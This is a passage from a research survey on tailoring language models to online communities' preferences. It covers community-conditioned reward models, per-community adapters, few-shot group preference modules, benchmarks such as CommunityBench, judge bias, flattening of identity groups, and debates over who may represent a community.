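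To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a question's subreddit from its text. It identified r/dentistry perfectly, but its F1 score for r/Conservative was only 31 out of 100. They found that ComPO beat the baseline less often when the classifier gave a high probability to the correct subreddit (coefficient −0.0234, p = 0.004).

The effect is statistically clear but very small. The coefficient applies to the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the right subreddit. Assuming natural logarithms, if ComPO wins 58% of comparisons when that probability is 1%, it would win about 55% when the probability is 99%. So questions that reveal their forum explain only a little of why the subreddit's name helps so modestly. Noisy votes are another likely reason, and many forums on the same theme may also prefer similar answers.

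Kumar and colleagues propose using this result in a system that sends questions with an obvious forum to a larger general model and keeps the community model for ambiguous ones. The difference is about three points across nearly the whole range, so the main justification would have to be lower computing costs rather than better quality.

### Community names in newer models

Llama-2 7B is far behind current models, which might make better use of a community's name. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a related task with Gemma 3 and Qwen3, two small models from 2025. The task was to classify each of 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits as being in its forum's top 5% by score or its bottom 70%.

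The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5. After tuning, Gemma scored 0.65 when given only the comment and 0.66 when also given the forum's name and description. Adding the comment being replied to raised the score to 0.71. Qwen's scores followed the same pattern.

The forum's name added about one point, as it did for ComPO's reward models, even though these models are newer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that tuning had already taught the models something about the forums, which would leave the name with little to add. However, the comments in their data date from 2016 and 2017, and their models judged existing comments instead of writing answers.

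A much larger model might be able to imitate a forum without tuning if the prompt names the forum. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro news articles about COVID-19 and asked them to write a Reddit comment on each. They compared these comments with 9,947 real reactions from 207 subreddits. When the prompt included the subreddit's name, both models' comments were closer to each forum's usual mood.

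The name helped much less with reactions to a particular article. Gemini 3.1 Pro's comments matched the forum's attitude (positive, negative or mixed) 63% of the time with the name and 59% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's match rate fell from 63% to 62% when the name was added. Wen and colleagues also found that gains in some communities came with losses in others, so the average can improve even when the model represents some forums less well. Neither this study nor *VASTU* repeats ComPO's main experiment, which tuned a model on preference pairs and compared its written answers.

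A name also gives members no way to see what the model has learned about them. *PrefPalette* addresses this by giving each of 45 subreddits a set of weights on qualities such as formality, humour and empathy, learned from the forum's preferences. The weights suggest that members value long answers in scholarly forums, sarcasm and directness in forums built around argument, and empathy in support forums. Members could read such weights and dispute them. PrefPalette's average prediction accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o wasn't trained on the forums' preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling communities.

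### A separate adapter for each community

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it affordable to train a separate version of a model for each community. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training adjusts:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling number. In Llama-2 7B, a typical $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. A developer can store one pair of thin matrices per community and load the right pair when a user arrives.

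ComPO also used LoRA, but trained one adapter for all the forums in a theme, and Ghaffari and colleagues trained each of their adapters on ten communities. When each community has its own adapter, that adapter learns only from that community, so the preferences of larger forums can't outweigh the community's own during training. A developer can also replace or delete one community's adapter without changing the others.

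Training a separate adapter for each community requires a lot of data. *SLM-Mod* (2024) trained adapters to moderate individual subreddits, using 8,000 moderation examples for each adapter and models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Preference tuning may need more or fewer examples, but only 42 of the 187 subreddits in ComPRed have at least 8,000 training pairs, and 47 have fewer than 1,000.

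Goyal and colleagues compared pooled and separate training in models that only classify comments. Each forum supplied the same amount of data, so a separate model learned from a fifteenth as much as the pooled one. The separate models still did slightly better:

| Type of model | One pooled model (AUROC) | Separate models (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.65 | 0.69 |
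| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a newer one | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The gap is four points for the simplest model and only one for the two language models. A capable pooled model can apparently learn many of the differences between forums from the text itself. Each forum in the study had about 5,000 comments, so the comparison does not cover small forums. Goyal and colleagues recommend a separate LoRA adapter for each community but leave testing this to future work.

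Separate training doesn't suit every community. *The Language of Approval* (2025) reports a larger average gain, from 0.654 for a pooled predictor of upvotes to 0.726 for separate ones. The communities that gained were those whose language differed most from the Reddit average. The pooled model worked better for communities whose language was closer to the average, and for forums built around memes and images, where the text contains little to learn from.

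A separate model for a community can also be trained to preserve disagreement within it. Yao and colleagues propose GDPO, a method in which the model predicts a belief held in the group and then gives an answer that fits it. They consider needing a different model for each group a limitation because it prevents groups from learning from each other.

### Inferring a group's preferences from a few answers

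*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces GPO, a method for groups with too little data for separate training. GPO leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small extra module on many groups. The module learns how a group's opinions on some questions relate to its opinions on others, and can then make predictions for a group that was not in its training data.

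Suppose the training groups that distrusted newspapers also tended to distrust television news. If a new group's answers show that it distrusts newspapers, the module can predict that it also distrusts television news.

Training works as follows:

1. The language model converts each survey question, together with one possible answer, into an embedding $x$. The share of the group that chose the answer is $y$.
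2. The software picks a training group at random and splits its questions into context and targets. For context questions the module sees both $x$ and $y$, and for targets it sees only $x$.
3. The module predicts the missing shares.
4. Training adjusts the module to make the real shares more probable, then repeats the process with another group and another split.

With $m$ context items out of $n$, training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

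$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, (x_1,y_1), \ldots, (x_m,y_m)\big)\right]$$

The module is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, but with only six layers. A transformer normally tracks the order of its inputs, but a group's opinions don't depend on the order of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues removed the position information. They also let each target draw on the context but not on other targets, so one bad prediction can't affect the next.

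For a new group, a developer gives the module some answered questions as context, and it predicts the group's preferences without further training. To change what the language model writes, the developer also has to use the module as a reward model, either to choose among several answers or to tune the language model.

### How well the few-example module worked

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US demographic groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the others. Alpaca 7B and Llama-2 13B Chat supplied the embeddings. For each new group, they gave the module 15 answered questions with Alpaca and 20 with Llama.

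Group Preference Optimization (GPO) scored each prediction on OpinionQA by how far it would have to shift to match the group's real answers, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% across four ordered options. A prediction of 50, 30, 10 and 10% would score 0.93. Predicting 25% for every option would score 0.83 without any knowledge of the group, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. GPO's average score with Alpaca was 0.92 when it trained on 40% of the groups and 0.95 when it trained on 80%.

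They compared GPO with seven alternatives:

- an equal share for every option
- the language model's own answers
- a prompt describing the group
- a prompt containing the group's answers to the context questions
- a language model tuned separately for each group
- a separate reward model for each group
- a language model tuned across many groups to use such examples in its prompt

On OpinionQA, the last of these came closest to GPO, which beat it by 7.1% on average. On GlobalOpinionQA, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. The tuned language model took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. On OpinionQA, putting a group's answers in the prompt of an untuned model did worse than telling it nothing about the group.

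Tuning separately for each group did better than prompting but worse than GPO. This is a fair test of what to do for a group with 15 answered questions, because GPO's advantage is that it can learn from other groups. The result doesn't show how an adapter trained on thousands of examples would compare.

Adding a description of the group slightly lowered GPO's score, by 0.01 to 0.02. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the small module, unlike a language model, has no information about what it means to be a Hindu or a Democrat. This has an advantage for representation, because the module relies on the answers of a group's members rather than on stereotypes attached to the group's name.

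GPO needs few examples, but it can still need answers from many people, because each example is the share of a whole group that gave an answer. If 200 union members each answer 15 questions, the developer collects 3,000 answers but has only 15 examples for GPO. If only the most active members reply, GPO will predict the preferences of active members on every other question too.

These results all concern multiple-choice surveys. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues explain how GPO could learn from choices between two written answers, but they did not test it. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using newer Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They applied GPO to individuals from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

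GPO predicted which answer a person preferred in 54% to 58% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 55% to 56% of PRISM pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Llama models given no information about the person scored 54% to 57% on Chatbot Arena and 52% to 54% on PRISM. The difference on Chatbot Arena was well within the margin of error.

Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only pairs on which five automated judges disagreed. A typical Chatbot Arena user had also supplied just seven pairs, and one person's choices are noisier than a group's average. The result is a reason to doubt that accuracy on survey questions will carry over to written answers, though it doesn't refute GPO's performance on groups.

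### What each design offers a small community

None of the published experiments above compares the three designs on the same preference pairs, so the comparison in this table is based partly on how the designs work.

| | Name in the prompt | Separate adapter | Few-example module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from each community | As few as 53 pairs in ComPRed, with no evidence that so few are enough | Probably thousands of examples | 15 to 20 questions, each answered by many members |
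| Adding a community | Train the shared model again, or try the name without training | Train one new adapter | Supply the answers, with no new training |
| Learning from other communities | Yes, through shared parameters | Only what the base model already contains | Yes, through patterns across groups |
| Evidence | Written answers on 187 subreddits, using Llama-2 | Mostly moderation and predicting votes | Mostly survey answers, using Alpaca and Llama-2 |

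In the gender and sexuality theme, r/childfree supplied 113,874 of the shared model's training pairs and r/transsupport supplied 53. Each pair counts equally, so r/childfree had more than 2,000 times as much influence on the model. Answers for r/transsupport must come mostly from larger forums such as r/asktransgender, and from whatever Llama-2 already associated with the forum's name. That may be better than training a separate adapter on 53 pairs, which are too few to learn much from. But if members of r/transsupport disagree with those of r/asktransgender, the shared model is unlikely to reflect the difference.

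A developer could give more weight to each pair from a small forum, or use a training objective that protects the worst-off group, but 53 pairs would still be little evidence of what a community wants. A developer could also train a shared model first and then give each large or unusual forum its own adapter. This would fit the finding that distinctive communities gain most from separate training.

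GPO carries a different risk for unusual groups. When it was trained on 40% of the groups in OpinionQA, it learned from about nine, some of them defined by broad categories such as income or political party. If a new group combines opinions in a way those nine did not, such as a religious order with radical economic views, GPO could make confident predictions from patterns that don't apply to it. Fifteen answers from the group might not include the ones that would reveal the mistake.

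## Testing whether a model matches a community

A developer who has trained a model for a community needs to check that its answers suit the members. Suppose someone on a running forum asks whether beginners should train every day, and four replies attract 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the members' support. A model could match the forum by picking the most popular reply, by predicting how support divides among the four, or by writing a reply that could pass as a member's. It could also infer from the pattern of support that the forum is for runners. A model may have one of these abilities and lack another, for example if it writes in convincing forum slang but recommends something that most members reject.

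### CommunityBench's four tasks

Lin and Wei's benchmark, CommunityBench, has a test for each of these abilities. It appeared in January 2026 and has 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. GPT-4o wrote the community profiles, using a subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts for its values and worldview and the top 20 comments in a thread for its style and range of opinion.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Measure |
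|---|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | A profile, a post and about four comments | The comment the community liked best | Accuracy |
| Distribution prediction | The same | Each comment's share of support | Jensen-Shannon divergence, Kendall's τ, accuracy on the favourite |
| Community-consistent generation | A profile and a post | A new reply | Elo rating |
| Community identification | A post, the comments, their shares of support and several profiles | The profile that fits | Accuracy |

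Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones, which Lin and Wei estimated from net scores. A perfect match gives 0. Kendall's τ measures only how well the order matches. It is the proportion of comment pairs that the model ranks correctly minus the proportion it ranks incorrectly, so random rankings average 0. An Elo rating, as in chess, rises when a model's replies beat those of other models.

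Lin and Wei tested 17 models. The table shows ten of them, including the highest and lowest scorers on preference identification.

| Model | Picks the favourite (%) | Divergence (lower is better) | Kendall's τ | Favourite in predicted shares (%) | Identifies the community (%) | Writing (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3 | 0.136 | 0.147 | 33.5 | 82.3 | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 32.3 | 84.3 | 256 |
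| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 25.2 | 48.5 | 272 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3 | 0.114 | 0.168 | 34.5 | 82.2 | 479 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 0.117 | 0.161 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 238 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.8 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 33.4 | 69.0 | −149 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 30.4 | 77.0 | −55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 0.113 | 0.009 | 9.6 | 29.2 | 812 |
| InternLM3-8B | 30.2 | 0.131 | 0.029 | 21.2 | 49.2 | −509 |
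| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 0.246 | 0.045 | 26.1 | 47.4 | −166 |

The best model picked the favourite of four comments 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Grok-4 had the highest τ, which means it ranked about 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Lin and Wei say that accuracy on the first task rises steadily with model size, but Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B, and Qwen2.5-72B was only 1.5 points ahead of a version a tenth of its size. They give no scores for models given no information about the community, so some of the 40% may come from spotting comments that would be popular anywhere.

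Community identification seems much more successful, with accuracy of up to 84%, but the models could do most of it without the preferences. When Lin and Wei removed the shares of support and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. A post about marathon shoes points to a runners' profile whichever reply the runners liked. GLM-4-32B relied more on the shares, keeping 70% of its accuracy without them, but its accuracy with them was only 67%.

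### A low divergence without the right order

DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest divergence of the 17 models, so by that measure it is the best at predicting the spread of opinion. But its rankings were no better than random, and its top prediction was the real favourite less than 10% of the time.

The formula for divergence explains how this can happen. If $P$ is the real set of shares, $Q$ is the prediction and $H$ is entropy (the measure of spread), then

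$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here are two predictions for the running forum, with divergence in bits:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D | Divergence | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% | – | – |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Right order, too confident | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.13 | 1 |

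The equal shares give a developer no information about the forum, but they score better than a prediction with every reply in the right order. Support in CommunityBench is usually spread over several comments, so a model that spreads its predicted support across the comments on every question will score well on divergence.

DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern, although the instructions discouraged equal shares. Its 9.6% accuracy in identifying the favourite is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counted ties or missing answers as wrong. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which may have cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Such a cutoff could also explain its low score on identifying communities, which Lin and Wei put down to reasoning models doing badly at rigid classification.

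Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, avoid the problem by measuring how much a prediction improves on equal shares, $U$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. On the study's scale, which is based on TVD, a prediction of equal shares scores 0, a perfect prediction scores 100, and the overconfident prediction above scores 3. In practice, the study divides by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when real opinion is evenly split. The study tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys and behavioural experiments. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than equal shares. Most of these datasets describe countries or broad populations, and the models did worse on specific demographic groups,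 especially religious and ideological ones.

Another safeguard is to check separately whether the model predicts the group's favourite answer. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* because they noticed that when a group's opinions are spread out, spread-out predictions can score better without being any closer to the group.

### Richer profiles and smaller communities

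Lin and Wei also varied how much information they gave the model about each community: basic information about the subreddit, GPT-4o's summary, or the raw conversation history. Predictions improved with each step. The summaries leave out a lot, and one version of the instructions to GPT-4o allowed only three points of at most 15 words each. Lin and Wei do not say whether the conversation history excluded the thread used in the test. If it didn't, part of the gain could come from having the answer in the model's input.

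Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei suggest that models do better where more data about a community exists. Noisy votes may also contribute, since the favourite in a quiet subreddit might lead by only two votes, and no model can predict a result decided by chance. The benchmark has fewer than two items per subreddit on average, so it can compare large subreddits with small ones but can't give a reliable score for any single subreddit.

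The gap matters for fairness because protecting minority norms was one of the main reasons for using community data. If accuracy is higher in larger communities, the benefits go mostly to communities whose members already supply much of the pooled data. An overall average can hide the harm. Suppose one forum has 90,000 members and ten others have 1,000 each, and a model picks the favourite 40% of the time in the large forum and 28% in the small ones. An update changes these figures to 42% and 20%. The average per member rises from 38.8% to 39.8%, even though the model has become worse than guessing in ten of the 11 forums.

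### Results for a 2026 model

None of the 17 models dates from 2026. The closest evidence for a newer model comes from Wen and colleagues, who included Gemini 3.1 Pro in their test of Reddit reactions to COVID-19 news. When given the subreddit's name, the model matched communities' attitudes 63% of the time. Choosing a tone at random would have matched 40% of the time, and copying the tone of the most upvoted real comment would have matched 68%. The model's result is good, but providing the name added only four percentage points.

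A model can match a community's overall rate of sarcasm without matching its reactions to individual articles. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's when the model had no information about the community. When it was given the subreddit's name and description and instructed to reason step by step, its rate fell to 22.5%. But its tone matched a real reaction to the same article only 31% of the time, no more often than before.

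Adding only the subreddit's name improved the match in tone for 95 subreddits and worsened it for 75. Each subreddit had about 10 or 11 posts in the test, so some of these changes are probably noise.

### Who judges the match

Votes show which existing comment was most popular, but a new reply has no votes, so it has to be judged another way. CommunityBench used GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of replies and decide by majority which better fitted the profile's tone and style. Lin and Wei checked these verdicts against the judgments of three human annotators. The models' majority verdict matched the annotators' judgment in 97% of the cases the annotators judged a win and 90% of those they judged a tie.

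The annotators were familiar with internet culture, but Lin and Wei did not recruit them from the communities, and told them to judge only from the profile. The high agreement therefore shows that people and models interpret GPT-4o's summary the same way, but not that members would recognise themselves in it or like the winning reply.

GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, was one of the models tested and helped to judge the answers. This is a concern because models can favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of openly available models and found that, after allowing for answer quality, judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In 55.4% of pairs, the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The CommunityBench judges are different models and may be more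 consistent, but Lin and Wei do not report testing both orders.

A separate question is whether community members would judge differently from outsiders. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked 321 people whether the writers of 1,198 posts were in distress. The posts came from six subreddits, including r/Veterans, r/NonBinary and r/daddit. Raters who shared the community's identity (insiders) knew which subreddit a post came from, but outsiders did not. Insiders' odds of agreeing with the community's overall judgement were 1.18 times those of outsiders. For example, if outsiders agreed 70% of the time, insiders would agree about 73% of the time.

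This difference is small, but a comparison between regular members and outsiders might find a larger one. Only 35% of the insiders used the subreddit even occasionally, and newcomers browsed it for five to ten minutes first. The design also can't separate the effect of sharing an identity from the effect of knowing where the post came from.

Unlike the language models, outsiders erred about equally in both directions, overestimating distress in 18% of cases and underestimating it in 19%. When a community saw little or no distress, the openly available models matched its judgement only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because they overestimated distress. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Giving the models information about the community reduced the overestimates but sometimes caused underestimates. A model used as a judge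 could therefore reward replies that treat ordinary complaints as crises, even when both community members and outsiders would disagree with that reading.

Models can still predict a community's judgements better than outsiders can. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared men's and women's predictions of each other's judgements with predictions from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It reports that people made more errors about the other gender, especially when women predicted men's judgements, while the model's error was similar for both. This supports using a model when a developer can't recruit community members, but the study covers only two very large groups.

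Asking a model to judge as a member of a group may not help the groups that most need it. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of human annotators. Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved the ratings of instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and profiles that combined two characteristics made it stronger.

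### Misportrayal and flattening

A model may judge or speak poorly for a group partly because much of the text about the group comes from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this idea with 3,200 people in the US, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, in 2025.

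Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered from the perspective of each identity, with 100 answers per group. Wang and colleagues then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six similarity measures for each model, giving 24 comparisons per question.

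When asked what life is like for someone with a given identity, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the task was to rate toxicity or rewrite a text more positively, so it may matter less for some kinds of annotation.

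Wang and colleagues also found flattening, meaning that each of the four models gave less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. Many of the models' answers about being non-binary described other people ignoring their pronouns, while real participants also wrote about using several sets of pronouns or about who counts as non-binary.

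Two simple remedies helped only partly. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to that group's. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's word choice produced gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

These models date from 2023, but flattening persists in newer ones. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found flattening in all eight models it tested, on personality, moral reasoning and self-introductions. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people's answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Wen and colleagues' test, the most upvoted real comments expressed 206 different tones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's comments on the same posts expressed 119.

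Training may make flattening worse. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, increases flattening. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and made them worse on questions where people are divided.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave very similar answers for groups that differ substantially. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, by contrast, group labels predicted the models' answers too strongly. Both can happen if a model has a strong stereotype for some labels and little information about others.

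Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that link text to its author's identity. Community preference data provide a similar link, so training on them might reduce misportrayal. Researchers would need to compare a tuned model's answers with both members' answers and outsiders' imitations to test this. Neither ComPO's evaluation nor CommunityBench includes this comparison.

### What a valid test would need

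A valid test needs community members whose judgements were not used to train the model or write the profile. ComPRed holds out threads but not people, so the same frequent voters can influence both the training data and the test. Recruiting separate members would show whether the model has learned about the community beyond its most active voters. These members should choose the answer they want themselves, because asking them to predict other members' choices has the same problem as asking outsiders to guess.

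The test also needs a ceiling based on how often members agree. A researcher could divide the test members into two random halves and count how often the halves have the same favourite. If the halves agreed on 70% of CommunityBench's questions, the best model's 40% would be a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling. If they agreed on only 45%, it would be three-quarters of the way. CommunityBench has no such figure, so it is unclear whether 40% is a poor score or a fairly good one.

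Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-BENCH*, give a human comparison for 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. People familiar with Reddit gave the expected answer 81% of the time, and the best of 13 models did so about 65% of the time. But GPT-4o had written the questions and the expected answers from samples of comments, so the 81% measures agreement with GPT-4o's reading of a community. (The paper also gives this agreement as 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If that is the source of the 81%, the true accuracy was higher.)

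Guessing a group's opinions more accurately than people outside it do is too low a standard for a model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 estimated how a group's opinions were distributed with an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people. The paper does not treat GPT-4's lower error as much of an achievement, because people are known to be bad at predicting the views of their political opponents.

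Finally, a test should report results for subgroups within each community. Suppose 80 mothers and 20 fathers from a parenting forum judge a model, and its answers suit 90% of the mothers but only 30% of the fathers. The overall score of 78% hides this gap, and Reddit's vote totals can't reveal it either. Even if a researcher recruits members directly, a sample of 20 fathers has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. To measure the gap well, the researcher would need to recruit a higher proportion of fathers than the forum has.

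## Who may speak for a community

Someone has to choose which community members to consult for a test, or for a dataset presented as a record of the community's preferences. A developer could ask a random sample, an elected committee or a forum's moderators, and call any of their answers the community's view. But finding out what members think is different from deciding for them, and a person who can help with one may have no standing to do the other.

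### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers use annotators in three different ways, often without saying which. Annotators may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, in which case their decision gives the developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree.

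Suppose a company is building a chatbot for an association of 10,000 people who stammer, and a member asks how to prepare for a job interview. One answer teaches techniques for hiding a stammer. The other suggests mentioning it to the interviewer at the start. Members disagree about this, because some want above all to sound fluent and others find the effort of hiding worse than the stammer. The company's choice of role changes almost everything about how it collects preferences:

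| Role | Who annotates | What the company asks | How it checks the answers | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who apply the company's policy reliably | Which answer fits our policy better? | Against its own labels, and by agreement among annotators | Takes the majority answer and treats disagreement as error |
| Evidence about a fact | Speech therapists | Given what you know, does this technique work? | By agreement among annotators | Usually takes the majority answer |
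| Evidence about preferences | Members who resemble the whole membership | Which answer would members prefer? | Not by agreement or its own labels, since members may really differ | Records the share who prefer each answer |
| Authority | Members chosen at random | As a representative of the association, which answer should the chatbot give? | Not by agreement or its own labels | Needs a further argument about fairness, with majority rule as one starting point |

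If 60 of 100 members choose the answer about mentioning the stammer, a company looking for evidence should record a 60/40 split, but a company that has given the members the authority to decide by majority vote should make the chatbot give that answer.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with their own preferences. When hiring annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a rough cut-off, which suits the extension role. The same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method in which selected groups decide a model's verdict, although the developer still chooses the groups and their proportions.

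Problems arise when a project mixes incompatible roles. If the company recruits members to represent the association and then drops those who disagree with its staff, it defeats its own purpose. If it only asks which answer is "better", some annotators will guess at company policy, some will guess at what members want, and some will give their own view. Coyne is most concerned about companies that advertise a community's authority while keeping control. If the chatbot then gives harmful advice, the community seems partly to blame, although the company made the decision.

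His remedy is to split a judgement into parts and assign each part its own role. Whether a technique reduces stammering is a factual question for therapists. The company may reasonably set the chatbot's tone, because it has an interest in how its product sounds. Neither therapists nor the company can look up whether the chatbot should encourage people to be open about a stammer, so that part most needs someone with authority. This approach requires collecting more data than just asking which answer is better, and the company must still decide how much each part counts.

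Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the people they stand for and the developer agrees to be bound by their decision. He doubts that a lone annotator has any authority just from doing the job.

### Resembling members and being chosen by them

Coyne's conditions combine two ideas that political theorists usually keep separate. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes standing for people by resembling them from acting for people who have authorised you. A random sample of 200 association members provides statistical representation. If 60% of all members favour mentioning the stammer, the share in the sample will usually be within seven points of that, although nobody chose these 200 people to speak. An elected chair provides authorised representation, even if she is among the 40% who do not favour mentioning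 it.

A sample that resembles the community has no instructions about what to do for other members, and they can't hold it to account for a bad decision. Authorisation settles who may act, but Pitkin points out that it does not ensure that they act in members' interests. For example, the company might ask to keep members' conversations to train its other products. Even if 180 of the 200 people in the sample agreed, they would be agreeing only for themselves. The chair may be able to sign an agreement for the association, but her signature would not be evidence that members like the idea.

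In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge answers with a conditional yes. Her reasons favour a representative who both holds the role and shares members' experience. Where a group has good reason to distrust outsiders, its members may speak more openly to one of their own. Shared experience also helps when a group has not yet formed a position on an issue, because its representative has no mandate to follow and must rely on her own sense of what matters. This second reason applies to chatbots, since users constantly ask them about things that no association has voted on. For example, the chair of a stammering association who has never stammered might not notice that advice to "just phone them" is a problem.

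Mansbridge also warns that choosing representatives for a shared trait can suggest that everyone with the trait thinks alike, and that members may watch a representative less closely because she resembles them.

The word "representative" makes the two kinds easy to confuse. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how its meaning differs across these fields and how it carries approval in all of them. A company that calls its 200 annotators representative might mean that their ages match the membership's, that they include people with every type of stammer, or that they can speak for the other members. Quotas and reweighting can support the first two claims but not the third.

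### When prominent members take over the role

Authorised representatives are rarely typical members. They tend to have spare time, education, confidence and contacts with the company. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022), in *Elite Capture*, argues that institutions often invite a disadvantaged group's most advantaged members to speak for it. As early as 1911, Robert Michels argued that even democratic parties come under the control of a few leaders, who acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack.

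In the stammering association, the chair might be a senior lawyer with a secure job who stopped hiding her stammer years ago and found it a relief. A member applying to a call centre may have good reason to want the techniques instead. If only the chair rates the answers, the data will leave out his preference but still carry the association's name.

Supporters of authorised representation have several replies, and each deals with part of the problem:

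- **Rotation** limits how long one person can shape the data. But each new representative has to learn the job, the standard may shift with every change, and the same small circle may supply all of them.
- **Random selection** removes the advantage that prominent people have in getting chosen. Coyne cites Alexander Guerrero (2014) and Eric Shoemaker (2024), who argue for choosing legislators by lot. People who accept the invitation may still differ from those who decline.
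- **Recall** lets members remove a representative who has served them badly. They can only do so if they know what she decided, so the association would have to publish her ratings or a fair summary.
- **Open deliberation** makes representatives explain their choices to people who can answer back. Confident speakers can dominate a meeting, though, and Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* warned in the 1970s that groups without formal leaders often have informal ones, whom nobody can vote out.

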